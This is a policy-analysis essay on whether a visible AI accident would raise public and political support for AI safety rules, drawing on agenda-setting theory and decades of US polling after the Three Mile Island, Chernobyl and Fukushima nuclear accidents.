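# How a visible AI accident might change public and political support for safety rules

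## How an accident can lead to new rules: terms and theories

Governments often tighten the rules on a technology after it has failed in public. Since the early 1970s, political scientists and psychologists have studied how this happens. Their main cases include oil spills, nuclear accidents and natural disasters. The question for AI is whether a visible failure would make people want stricter rules, and whether governments would then pass them.

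A visible AI accident is a harmful or alarming event that news outlets report widely and that the public attributes to an AI system. The term includes near misses that frighten people but excludes harmful errors that nobody outside the company hears about. Safety rules are binding requirements on those who build or deploy AI, such as testing, incident reporting, licensing, liability or powers to shut a system down. A company's voluntary promises do not count, even if the company keeps them. People who work on AI safety call an accident a "warning shot" if it is serious enough to show a danger but small enough to leave time to respond.

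### The links between an event and a law

For an accident to lead to new rules, news outlets have to cover it long enough for most people to hear of it. Those people have to conclude that the technology is riskier than they had thought. They may also revise their trust in the companies and agencies in charge, which is a separate judgement, since someone can think that a machine is dangerous and that its owners have it under control. Some people then come to favour rules that they used to oppose or had no view on. Researchers distinguish this support from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, because a person can favour a rule without thinking about it again. Politicians have to put the issue on their agenda, the short list of things they are working on. A legislature then has to enact a rule, and an agency with staff and money has to enforce it.

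Events do not always follow this order. A regulator with existing powers can act within days, before anyone runs a poll, and a politician's speech can itself become the news that alarms people. Still, any one step can fail to happen even when the others do. Suppose that an AI system at a chain of pharmacies sends out wrong doses and forty people go to hospital. The story leads the news for a week, and support for compulsory testing of such systems rises from 60% to 72%. But the issue's salience does not rise, and hardly anyone names AI as one of the country's main problems. The committee that would hear a testing bill is busy with the budget. By the time it meets again, the chain has withdrawn the system and the bill's sponsor has moved on, so the law stays the same despite the large change in opinion.

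Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problems. In the 1970s the Harris polling firm asked Americans to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the next president or Congress to do something about, and the share who named pollution or ecology dropped sharply after 1970. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* attributes the drop to the rise of other issues and to people's tendency to name whatever dominates the press and television news. Such a drop is not evidence that people had stopped wanting clean air.

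### Measuring a change in opinion

Most of the evidence comes from repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters ask a new sample of people the same question each time, whereas in a panel survey they ask the same people each time. Four measures cover most of what either kind of survey can show about an accident's effect on opinion.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Net support | percentage in favour − percentage opposed | 55% in favour, 35% opposed: +20 |
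| Opinion shift | first comparable poll after the event − last comparable poll before it | 60% before, 45% after: −15 points |
| Persistence | (level before − level at time *t*) ÷ (level before − lowest level) | 60% before, 45% at the lowest, 54% two years on: 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4 |
| Change in the partisan gap | gap between the parties' supporters after − gap before | Democrats 70%, Republicans 60% before; 80% and 62% after: the gap grows from 10 to 18, a change of +8 |

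A persistence of 1 means that opinion has not recovered since its lowest point, and 0 means that it is back where it started. The figure is negative if support ends up higher than before the accident. If an accident raises support, as one would expect for safety rules, the formula uses the highest level instead of the lowest. The polls must be strictly comparable, because a small change in the wording of a question can move the answers as much as an accident does. If the last poll before the accident is two years old, the measured shift will also include the effects of whatever else happened in those two years.

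Poll results can also change by chance. Two samples of 1,000 people will give slightly different results even if public opinion hasn't changed. For an answer that half the public gives, the standard error in one poll is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such polls is √2 times as large, or 2.2 points. If opinion hasn't changed, the difference will be within 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points, in 95 cases out of 100. So a change of about 4 points in one answer can be due to chance alone.

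Net support is noisier, because replacing one opponent in the sample with one supporter moves it by two. If *p* is the share in favour, *q* the share opposed and *n* the sample size, the standard error of net support is √([*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²] ÷ *n*). With an evenly split public and nobody undecided, the standard error is 3.2 points for one poll of 1,000 people and 4.5 points for the change between two such polls, so a change of almost 9 points can be chance. The partisan gap is noisier still. A poll of 1,000 Americans may include only 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans, and a change in the gap depends on four of these small groups, two in each poll. Chance alone can change the gap by about 10 points, so the +8 in the table would not prove a real change.

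These figures assume simple random samples. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which usually widens the margins somewhat. Panels, which survey the same people repeatedly, have smaller margins because people tend to give the same answers each time. If answers correlate at 0.7 from one wave to the next, the margin shrinks from 4.4 points to 2.4.

Measured persistence also tends to be too low, because the lowest poll after an accident partly reflects sampling error. If support falls from 60% to 55% and stays there, five polls of 1,000 people will scatter around 55%, and the lowest will on average be near 53%. Dividing the 5-point drop in a later poll at 55% by the apparent initial drop of 7 points gives a persistence of about 0.7, even though support never recovered. The measure is close to useless for small shifts and becomes informative only when the initial drop is well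 beyond sampling error.

The ceiling effect matters for safety rules because support for a rule that most people already favour has little room to rise. If an accident wins over a quarter of those who did not yet favour a rule, support rises by 15 points if 40% favoured it before, but by only 5 points if 80% did. The accident was equally persuasive in both cases, but the 5-point rise is barely larger than polling noise. Support that stays at 80% after an accident is therefore weak evidence that people were unmoved. The effect may show up instead in the share who *strongly* favour the rule or in salience.

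### Policy windows and focusing events

The best-known account of how an issue comes up for decision is in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He built on the "garbage can" model of organisations from 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision arise independently of one another, and nobody can predict which of them will come together.

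Kingdon sorted the activity of government into three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to see as needing action, because of complaints about existing programmes or a major event. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The politics stream contains elections, changes of government and the national mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, a limited period in which a stalled proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in their account of research on Kingdon's framework, describe the window as an often fleeting chance to join the three streams. Policy entrepreneurs do the joining. They are advocates who have a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

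In Kingdon's theory, an accident acts mainly on the problem stream, so it can produce a law only if somebody has already drafted a workable proposal and the politicians in office are willing. Otherwise the window closes. The Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* lists Kingdon's reasons why a window might close: the problem seems fixed, people decide that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single alternative emerges. At the invented pharmacy chain, withdrawing the faulty system would have closed the window by making the problem seem fixed. Kingdon warns, in a passage quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, that advocates who miss a window must wait for the next one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows for major change open but most close before anyone can exploit them,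 sometimes because attention has shifted to a different problem.

Kingdon also found, according to Mowl's summary of that part of the book, that transport policy is more sensitive to crises than health policy, partly because transport is less visible day to day and partly because its disasters, such as plane crashes, kill many people at once. If low visibility is part of the reason, an accident should make the least difference to subjects that are already in the news every week, as AI now is.

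Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. The timing matters because officials and industry usually know about a problem first and can agree among themselves on how to describe it. When a tanker runs aground on a reef, they don't have that head start, and groups that had been losing the argument get a hearing. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that only some disasters changed the agenda and eventually policy. He therefore calls them *potential* focusing events. Birkland and Schwaeble's *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that such events work differently at different times and in different policy domains.

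Birkland's theory predicts that official attention will rise quickly, and that new law will follow mainly where organised groups can use the event to argue that an existing policy failed. It does not predict how much public opinion will change. An AI company may know about a failure of its own system for days or weeks before anyone else does, and can then publish the news together with its own explanation and a list of fixes. Under Birkland's definition, such an accident is a weaker focusing event than an oil spill, even if it is more dangerous.

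### Attention that rises and fades

Anthony Downs (1972) focused more on what happens after the public becomes alarmed. In *Up and down with ecology*, he argued that public attention to most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle", which reflects the habits of the media and the public more than changes in the problem itself.

At first, only some experts and interest groups care about the problem, though it is often worse then than it will ever be again. Then a dramatic series of events brings what Downs called "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People are frightened but confident that something effective can be done soon. They lose that confidence as they learn what a solution would cost and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars, for example, cause smog, but people like having them. Interest then declines as some people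 get discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others get bored. By this time, people have usually begun to pay attention to a newer issue. For a long time afterward, the original problem gets little attention, though interest occasionally returns.

Downs made two further claims that many readers overlook but that matter as much as his point that attention fades. First, agencies and programmes set up during the period of alarm almost always survive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government founded early in its "War on Poverty" and which was still running after poverty had dropped out of the headlines. Second, problems that have been through the cycle keep a higher average level of attention than problems that have not. In terms of the measures above, the persistence of salience should be low but above zero.

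He thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting in themselves once the dramatic pictures stop. An AI accident would probably fit this description, because few people would be hurt directly, many people use the products, and a dispute about testing standards is not exciting to watch on television.

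Peters and Hogwood (1985) checked part of the argument against records of how the US government created and reorganised its agencies. Activity in a policy area peaked either during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. This supports the view that governments set up agencies while public attention is high. It does not show that public concern causes the activity, since setting up agencies also attracts news coverage, which could itself raise concern.

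### Long calm and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once. They argue that this happens because governments, like people, can concentrate on only a few things at a time, so they leave most subjects to small communities of specialists, officials and interested companies. They call a community dominated by one interest a policy monopoly. It has institutions that make the decisions and a simple, attractive image that justifies them. As long as outsiders stay indifferent, it can absorb pressure for change through negative feedback, much as a thermostat counteracts changes in temperature.

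Sometimes the image changes, and people who had left the subject to experts feel entitled to a say. Legislators who had never dealt with it hold hearings, the hearings make news, and the news brings in more people. Each change makes the next one larger, which is positive feedback. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, give American crime policy as an example. In the late 1960s, during a period of riots in the cities, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After that the three trends diverged. According to the essay, nobody can tell which of the three drove the others.

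In this theory, an issue must reach the national agenda before a large policy change can happen, but reaching it doesn't guarantee change, because opponents can still weaken a reform at the decision stage. If a reform succeeds, it lasts, because the institutions it creates remain after the public loses interest. Campaigners in the United States can also try more than one part of government, so those whom Congress turns away may succeed with a state legislature or a court.

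It is less clear how much of this depends on an accident. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for the book that made the theory known, sets out a plan to trace eight issues across the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and air transport. It says that in 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter", and that two decades later, around 1975, they were just as convinced that it was dangerous. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the industry's most famous American failure, happened in 1979. If the dates are right, the accident confirmed a change in opinion that was already well under way. The 2006 essay makes the general point with a sandpile, on which grains fall one at a time until one of them sets off a landslide. A punctuation can follow from a single large event or from minor events that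 accumulate.

The theory explains the effects of past accidents better than it predicts those of new ones. It implies that most accidents will change almost nothing and a few will change policy for decades, but it gives little help in telling which kind has just occurred.

### The accident as a signal

Psychologists started with a different question: why some accidents that kill nobody cause an uproar while some hazards that kill thousands every year do not. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework for both cases in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. An event gives off signals, which pass through "stations" such as scientists, the agencies that manage the risk, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, friends and colleagues. Each station strengthens some signals, weakens others and passes the result on. The features of the information that matter most are its volume,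 how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols it carries. During the Three Mile Island accident, for instance, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days spread fear far beyond Pennsylvania.

People's responses then have effects of their own. Kasperson and colleagues include among these stricter regulation, higher insurance costs, lost sales, protest and distrust of other technologies. The effects can spread well beyond the company at fault. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter. An AI accident might similarly hurt competitors that hoped to profit from it.

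The framework also covers the opposite case, attenuation, in which a society takes less notice of a hazard than the experts think it should. The examples given in 1988 were indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. Attenuation can begin very early. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency treated the fumigant ethylene dibromide mainly as a contaminant of food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded petrol also released the chemical into the air. Journalists and the public heard about the contaminated food and water but not about the releases into the air.

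Which accidents get amplified depends partly on their signal value, a concept that Kasperson and colleagues took from Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). The psychologist Paul Slovic had earlier developed the idea with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in *Modeling the societal impact of fatal accidents* (1984). Analysts at the time often modelled an accident's societal impact as the number of deaths *N* raised to some power α, with α above 1 if one disaster that kills a hundred people is worse than a hundred accidents that kill one each. Slovic and his colleagues argued that no function of *N* was adequate, because people also treat an accident as a sign of what may happen in the future. People learn little from a train wreck that kills many, since they already know roughly how trains fail. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory may suggest to them that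 the people in charge do not understand the risk or cannot control it, and that worse accidents will follow.

The theories' most pointed prediction about AI is that a failure with no casualties could move opinion more than one with several deaths, if it looked like evidence that the developers had lost control. Other events can send a similar signal. Kasperson and colleagues list an official's resignation on grounds of conscience, which suggests that managers are hiding something, and a public quarrel among scientists, which suggests that the experts do not understand the hazard.

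An obvious weakness of the framework is that, once the public's reaction is known, an analyst can label any strong reaction amplification and any weak one attenuation. The framework's creators called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict a particular public response. Signal value has the same problem unless researchers measure it separately, by asking people what they think an accident means for the future before looking at how it changed their support for rules.

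### Where the theories disagree

The accounts overlap a good deal, and Baumgartner and Jones borrowed openly from Downs. But some of the accounts' predictions differ, and researchers can check these against polls and legal records.

If Slovic is right, the size of the opinion shift after an accident depends on what the accident seems to reveal, and the death toll predicts it poorly. Kingdon, in Mowl's summary, found that powerful symbols and policymakers' own experiences mostly reinforce concerns that already exist. If accidents work the same way, the largest shifts should come where people were already uneasy, and a startling failure of a well-liked technology should shift opinion less than its novelty suggests. Comparing accidents across technologies can help to separate these two explanations, and so can experiments that vary the number of victims and the apparent cause in an otherwise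 identical invented accident.

Downs expects a fast decline, while Baumgartner and Jones allow for a change that lasts for decades. Much of the apparent conflict arises because Downs wrote about public attention, while Baumgartner and Jones wrote about a technology's image, which depends on what people believe. Support for a technology could stay low for twenty years after everyone has stopped talking about the accident. Low persistence in "most important problem" answers therefore does not count against Baumgartner and Jones, but low persistence in support would, at least for that accident. Kasperson and colleagues expected some technologies to acquire a lasting stigma but said that research still had to establish how durable it is.

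The theories disagree most about how much public opinion affects lawmaking. In the social amplification framework, public alarm is a main route by which an accident leads to regulation, so larger shifts in opinion should bring more regulation. Kingdon considers a finished proposal and a willing government decisive, so a law could follow an accident with no measurable shift in opinion, and a huge shift could produce no law. The number and timing of laws passed after accidents are direct evidence on this question. A law passed within months, from a draft that was already in circulation, fits Kingdon's theory, while one passed only after the fourth or fifth similar accident fits the sandpile model better.

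None of the five accounts covers political parties in much detail. Kasperson and colleagues, writing in 1988, come closest. They note that when a risk becomes an issue in an election campaign, views polarise and people settle into positions that new facts hardly shift. But they did not work out how elite cues, the signals politicians give their followers about what to think, might lead each party's supporters to interpret the same accident differently. If that happens, the average shift in opinion could be close to zero even though both parties' supporters have moved a long way in opposite directions.

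## American opinion on nuclear power after three accidents

American pollsters were already asking regularly about nuclear power when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down on 28 March 1979. They kept asking after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, and after a tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima, in Japan, in March 2011. No other technology has such a long record of public opinion before and after visible accidents.

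No single polling question covers all three accidents. From the mid-1970s, the polling firms Harris and Cambridge Reports asked whether people favoured building more nuclear plants. The pollster Ann Bisconti has a series from 1983 on whether people favour using nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity, and Gallup has asked about its use since 1994. Questions that mention electricity usually get more favourable answers, so changes within a series are more informative than comparisons of levels between series.

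### Three Mile Island in the Harris polls

The accident released little radiation and killed nobody, though about 144,000 people temporarily left their homes. For the magazine Resources, the sociologist Robert Mitchell reviewed more than forty polls taken in the nine months after the accident. His main evidence was the Harris question on building more plants, on which supporters led opponents by the following margins.

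| Harris poll | Lead of supporters (points) | Share of the loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 | – |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 | 100% |
| August 1979 | 19 | 28% |
| October–November 1979 (two polls) | below 0 | over 100% |
| January 1980 | 12 | 56% |

The last column shows persistence, the share of the lost lead that had not been recovered. Supporters' lead over opponents fell by 25 points after the accident. In August it was still 7 points below its level before the accident, so 28% of the loss remained (7 ÷ 25). In January it was 14 points below, or 56%. These figures treat the first poll after the accident as the low point. The true low came in the autumn, when opponents outnumbered supporters on two occasions. Measured against that low, less than 54% of the loss remained in January.

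Polls up to August suggested that the public was getting over the accident, but the lead disappeared again after the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, published its report in late October. Mitchell connects the two events, and a report that puts an accident back on the front pages could well have this effect. Antinuclear protests that autumn may also have contributed, and it is impossible to tell from the polls how much each mattered. Firebaugh, in *Public Attitudes and Information on the Nuclear Option*, notes that a demonstration in New York drew 200,000 people and that protesters tried direct action at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire.

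Some of the movement may be noise. If each poll questioned about 1,000 people, two readings of the lead can differ by 8 points by chance. The original fall and the autumn slump were both much larger than that, so the uneven recovery was real, but the 7-point difference between August and January could be due to chance. Assuming the same sample size, the persistence in January could have been anywhere from about 28% to 84%.

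The Cambridge polls are a useful check on Harris's. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981) collected 228 surveys for the US Department of Energy in *Nuclear Power and the Public*. They report that Cambridge found 50% in favour of more plants and 32% opposed just before the accident, 39% and 44% afterwards, and 46% and 38% in the next poll. Net support therefore fell from +18 to −5 and then rose to +8, which leaves 43% of the loss. It averaged about +5 from the accident to June 1981, so 56% of the initial loss persisted on average. The match with Harris's January figure is partly luck, but the two firms used separate samples and found a similar drop and a similarly incomplete recovery. Rankin and colleagues found no significant trend in either series back towards its old level in those two years.

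Opposition grew more than support shrank. Taking the two series together, Rankin and colleagues put support at about 54% before the accident and 47% from that summer on, while opposition rose from 28% to 42%. The undecided share fell from 18% to 12%, but the polls sampled different people each time, so they cannot show whether undecided people became opponents. Men's views returned almost to their earlier level within two years, but women's did not.

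### Stricter rules, but not closure

Support for a technology is only indirectly a measure of support for safety rules. Gallup came closer to the second when it asked whether plants were safe enough under existing regulations or should cut back operations until stricter ones were in place. Gallup found 40% for cutting back in 1976, 66% in the week after Three Mile Island began, and 55% in 1980. By the persistence formula, 58% of the rise was left. (Rankin and colleagues also list a Gallup poll from June 1979 with only 40% for cutting back. All three of its percentages are identical to those from June 1976, so it is probably a copying error.)

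Most Americans wanted the nuclear industry supervised more closely but did not want to abolish it. In a May 1979 Roper poll, whose figures Firebaugh reproduces, 79% favoured keeping plants at least 50 miles from population centres, 75% favoured a local vote on new plants, and 69% wanted federal safety inspectors inside plants around the clock. Half wanted existing plants closed until their systems had been reviewed and improved. Only 29% wanted no new plants at all, and 14% wanted every plant closed for good. In September 1980, 59% of Maine voters rejected a ban that would have shut the state's one operating plant.

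Support for new plants lost almost all of its lead over opposition after the accident, but ratings of nuclear plants' safety barely moved, and the two results seem hard to reconcile. Harris asked how safe the plants were in October 1978 and again in the week after the accident. The share answering "very safe" fell from 26% to 21%, but "somewhat safe" rose from 38% to 46%, and "not so safe" rose by only 2 points, to 30%.

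The accident may have changed beliefs that the safety question did not capture. Between 50% and 75% of people, depending on the wording, rejected the idea that it was a freak occurrence. In the Washington area, 52% thought a much worse accident was at least somewhat likely. Majorities consistently accused the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, of concealing the danger. People can still call reactors "somewhat safe" and decide they do not want more of them run by companies like that one. This fits Slovic's idea that people treat an accident as a sign of what is to come, although no pollster at the time tested it directly.

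Poll results also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Mitchell compared twelve questions that linked building more plants to a statement about safety, and found that opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question contained. That is larger than any shift in opposition that the accident itself produced. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions had been answered, yet only 21% to 26% objected to the government licensing more plants if it insisted on better safety standards. Campaigners on either side could therefore have chosen an honest poll showing that the public agreed with them.

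### Had opinion turned before the accident?

Mitchell called the longer-term reaction "relatively mild" and gave two explanations. The first was that the accident was ambiguous. Nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, but people could equally say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe, and they tended to choose the interpretation that fit their existing views. The second was that much of the shift had happened before the accident. Both the Harris and the Cambridge series showed opposition rising in the preceding months. In October 1978 Harris found that 56% opposed having a nuclear plant in their community and 35% were in favour, and the answers had hardly changed when CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question shortly after the accident.

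Rankin and colleagues at the Battelle research centre disagreed about the trend in opinion on new plants in general. They fitted a straight line to each series for the four years before the accident and found no significant slope in either, so they thought the fall did not simply continue an earlier decline. Their test would miss a downturn confined to the last few months before the accident, which is what Mitchell described. But Mitchell relied on a handful of polls, which sampling error could easily have skewed.

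In one series of polls, the share of Americans who would accept a nuclear plant in their area fell from 57% in 1971 to 43% in August 1978 and 28% in 1980, so about half of the decline came before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Many people had evidently become unwilling to live near a reactor while still thinking that the country should build them. Support for building reactors in general held up until the accident, then fell too.

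An earlier episode shows how easy it is to read too much into a single poll. In early 1976, three General Electric engineers resigned to join a campaign against nuclear power, and a federal safety engineer resigned saying that all reactors were unsafe. Resignations on grounds of conscience are the kind of signal that Kasperson and colleagues expected to alarm people, and the Harris poll that April was out of line with the others. But Cambridge polled in the same month and found nothing unusual, and Rankin and colleagues suspected that the Harris result was a sampling accident.

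The abstract of Mitchell's article, *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, states that support "did not erode", a stronger claim than he made. His own figures contradict the abstract, because the lead was still less than half its former size after nine months. "Mild" is defensible if the comparison is with the collapse that antinuclear campaigners expected.

### Chernobyl and the long decline

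By the late 1980s nuclear power was much less popular than it had been in 1980. CBS News polls cited by Ramana (2011) found that support for building more plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after Three Mile Island and 34% after Chernobyl. Opposition to a plant in one's own area rose from 60% in April 1979 to 73% in June 1986 in Gallup polls, and the share who wanted to cut back nuclear power until stricter rules were in place returned to 66%.

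The second and third polls were taken seven years apart, and the polls alone cannot show when support fell during that time. Support may therefore not have dropped in two steps, one for each accident, even though the numbers look that way.

The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap studied three decades of polls in a 1994 article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. According to Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001), a large majority supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, the public became ambivalent after it, and Chernobyl then "crystallized opposition", which hardly changed afterwards. In March 1999, 60% still opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. On this view, an accident can reduce public support for a long time, particularly if another follows before the effect of the first has worn off.

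Rosa gave a different account in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*. There he dates the strong growth in opposition to the early 1980s, links much of it to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and finds that Chernobyl had little effect. The chart in his article marks the build-up between the two accidents. The link with weapons is plausible, because many people associate reactors with bombs. Whichever account is right, a good part of the decline attributed to Chernobyl probably came before it.

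Bisconti (2021) argues in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* that support for new plants took three years to drop after Three Mile Island. In 1979 Americans were worried about energy because of the revolution in Iran and the fuel shortage that followed. By 1982 that worry had passed, and so had the feeling that the country needed more reactors. She says that after Chernobyl, support dipped slightly and was higher by the autumn, while confidence in the safety of American plants rose.

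She was not a neutral observer. In 1986 she was researching which safety messages reassured the public, working through the US Council for Energy Awareness, the industry body that later became the Nuclear Energy Institute. Within a week of the Chernobyl explosion, an advertisement in the *Washington Post* and elsewhere explained that American plants had containment structures and Chernobyl did not. That May, 66% of Americans recalled hearing about differences between Soviet and American plants. If opinion held up in 1986, the campaign may be part of the reason. She gives some of the credit to it and some to national pride.

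Her claim about 1979 is wrong as stated, since both Harris and Cambridge recorded a large fall in support within weeks of the accident. But she may be right about what came next. In Cambridge's polls, support was back at 49% in September 1980, almost its level before the accident, and then fell in every poll to June 1981. That pattern suggests a fast drop, a partial recovery while energy was scarce, and a second, slower decline as the shortage eased. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, a survey of the Roper Center's poll archive, reports that in 1979 Americans named energy as the country's most important problem more often than anything except inflation and the cost of living, which supports this timing.

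### Fukushima and the missing comparison

Support for nuclear power was unusually high when the third accident happened. In 2010, Gallup had found 62% of Americans in favour of using nuclear energy, and Bisconti had found 74%. The accident's immediate effect on American opinion was modest, and far smaller than in some other countries. In a Quinnipiac poll, 38% said that the accident made them less likely to support new plants and 57% said that it made no difference. These answers are poor evidence of the accident's effect, because people are bad at reporting what changed their minds and those who were already opposed can also say "less likely".

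Over a longer period the series do fall. Researchers at the University of Oklahoma have surveyed Americans every year since 2006, and in Innovation News Network they report that more than half of those with an opinion supported new reactors before Fukushima, and less than half for nearly a decade after it. (They leave out the unsure, who were between a fifth and a quarter of the sample in 2022.)

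Soni (2018), in *Out of sight, out of mind?*, set out to test whether the change was lasting. She compiled seven years of American survey data and analysed them by logistic regression, a method for outcomes that have only two values, such as supporting nuclear energy or not. It works with odds. If 60 people in 100 are supporters, the odds of support are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and if support falls to 50 the odds fall to 1. With *p* as the probability that a respondent is a supporter, the model has the form

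ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where the *x*'s are characteristics such as the respondent's age or the year of the survey, and each *b* measures how the log of the odds changes with one of them while the others stay fixed. An analyst can therefore check whether support was lower in later years among otherwise similar people. Soni found a gradual decline after the accident and no return to the earlier level.

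She also says it is not clear whether Fukushima was the only cause. No refinement of the model would settle the matter, because there is no comparison group of otherwise similar Americans who never heard of Fukushima. The accident's effect therefore can't be separated from the effects of the many other national changes after March 2011. For example, natural gas became cheap, and wind and solar power took over much of the discussion about climate.

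The Gallup series shows how the persistence formula can mislead. Support for nuclear power fell from a peak of 62% in 2010 to a low of 44% in 2016, and stood at 61% in 2025. The formula gives a persistence of 1 ÷ 18, or 6%, which suggests that the Fukushima accident greatly reduced support and that the effect then almost disappeared. But supporters still outnumbered opponents in 2015, four years after the accident, and Gallup attributed the 2016 low mainly to cheap oil and gas. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the low had little to do with Fukushima.

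Bisconti's safety ratings also fell late. They stayed high until 2014, three years after Fukushima, and then declined until 2021. She attributes the decline to nuclear power dropping out of the debate, rather than directly to safety concerns. Fukushima had demoralised the industry and stopped most of its building plans, she says, which left no new plants to discuss. If she is right, the accident lowered support indirectly, through the industry's reaction.

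### The recovery of the 2020s

Support for nuclear power has since matched or passed its earlier peaks. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) and Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* both put it at about six in ten in the spring of 2025. Bisconti's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2025) found higher support, and Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026) found higher support still. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) used two different questions.

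| Poll | Date | What respondents favoured | Share | Earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2025 | Using nuclear energy for electricity | 61% | 55% (2023) |
| Pew Research Center | April–May 2025 | More nuclear plants | 59% | 43% (2020) |
| Bisconti | May 2026 | Using nuclear energy for electricity | 77% | 72% (2025) |
| Gallup | March 2026 | More emphasis on nuclear power | 46% | 39% (2021) |
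| Gallup | March 2026 | A nuclear plant in their area | 45% | 40% (2007) |

The direction is the same in every row, but the levels of support differ by more than 30 points. Bisconti's 77% comes from an online panel in which the other 23% counted as opposed. World Nuclear News' *Surveys show US public support for nuclear energy* describes a 2024 poll in 23 states that found only 40% in support and 27% opposed, with the remaining third on neither side.

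Much of the present support is also weak. In Bisconti's latest survey, 30% strongly favour nuclear energy and 5% strongly oppose it, while almost two thirds hold milder views. In 2025 she showed people a single graph of how reliably different power sources run, and opposition immediately fell from 28% to 15%. If one favourable graph can change opinion that much, an accident could presumably move it the other way. A majority (53%) still oppose a plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001.

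### Accidents, prices and climate

De Kirby and Nordhaus (2022) reviewed fifty years of research in *Nuclear Cognition*, written for the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power. They conclude that long-run changes in support follow public perceptions of energy scarcity more than fear of accidents or concern about the climate. They list falling oil prices and the rising cost of building plants among the causes of the 1980s collapse in support, along with the two accidents and the antinuclear movement.

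Polls suggest that energy prices and supply also affect support for nuclear power. In the 1970s, Harris asked people whether a nuclear plant in their community would be worthwhile if its electricity were more expensive or cheaper than other kinds. The favourable share was about 60 points higher at 50% cheaper than at 20% more expensive. Rankin and colleagues found that believing the country needed nuclear power to end its dependence on Arab oil predicted acceptance of a local plant almost as strongly as beliefs about safety did. In 2026, 44% of people who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. Gallup also mentions inflation and the power needs of AI data centres as background to the rise in support. Microsoft and other technology companies are now backing nuclear power, including a project to restart a reactor at Three Mile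 Island.

It is less clear how concern about the climate affects support for nuclear power. When Pew asked supporters for their main reason in 2025, 40% said that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon. Yet in every Oklahoma survey from 2006 to 2022, the people most worried about climate change were less likely than others to support conventional nuclear power, and once the researchers took account of reliability and energy independence, the environmental benefits had little or no effect on support. People may be giving a respectable reason for a view they hold on other grounds, or the link between climate concern and support may have changed since 2022.

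Plant costs and oil prices do not explain the first weeks after Three Mile Island, when opinion moved 25 points between one poll and the next. The fuel shortage in the spring of 1979 should have raised support, so the accident's immediate effect may have been larger than the polls suggest. After Fukushima, cheap gas also pushed support down, so either it or the accident could have caused the slow decline of those years. It is similarly hard to isolate Three Mile Island's effect on the industry. Ramana thinks it is no coincidence that America built almost no new plants after the accident, but Rosa dates the last reactor order to 1978, the year before it.

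## Why the same nuclear accident moved some countries and not others

The American polls can't separate an accident's effect from the effects of everything else happening in the United States at the time. Comparing countries helps because people in Toronto, Stockholm and Paris heard about the same accident in the same week. If opinion moves in one country but not in another, the severity of the accident can't explain the difference.

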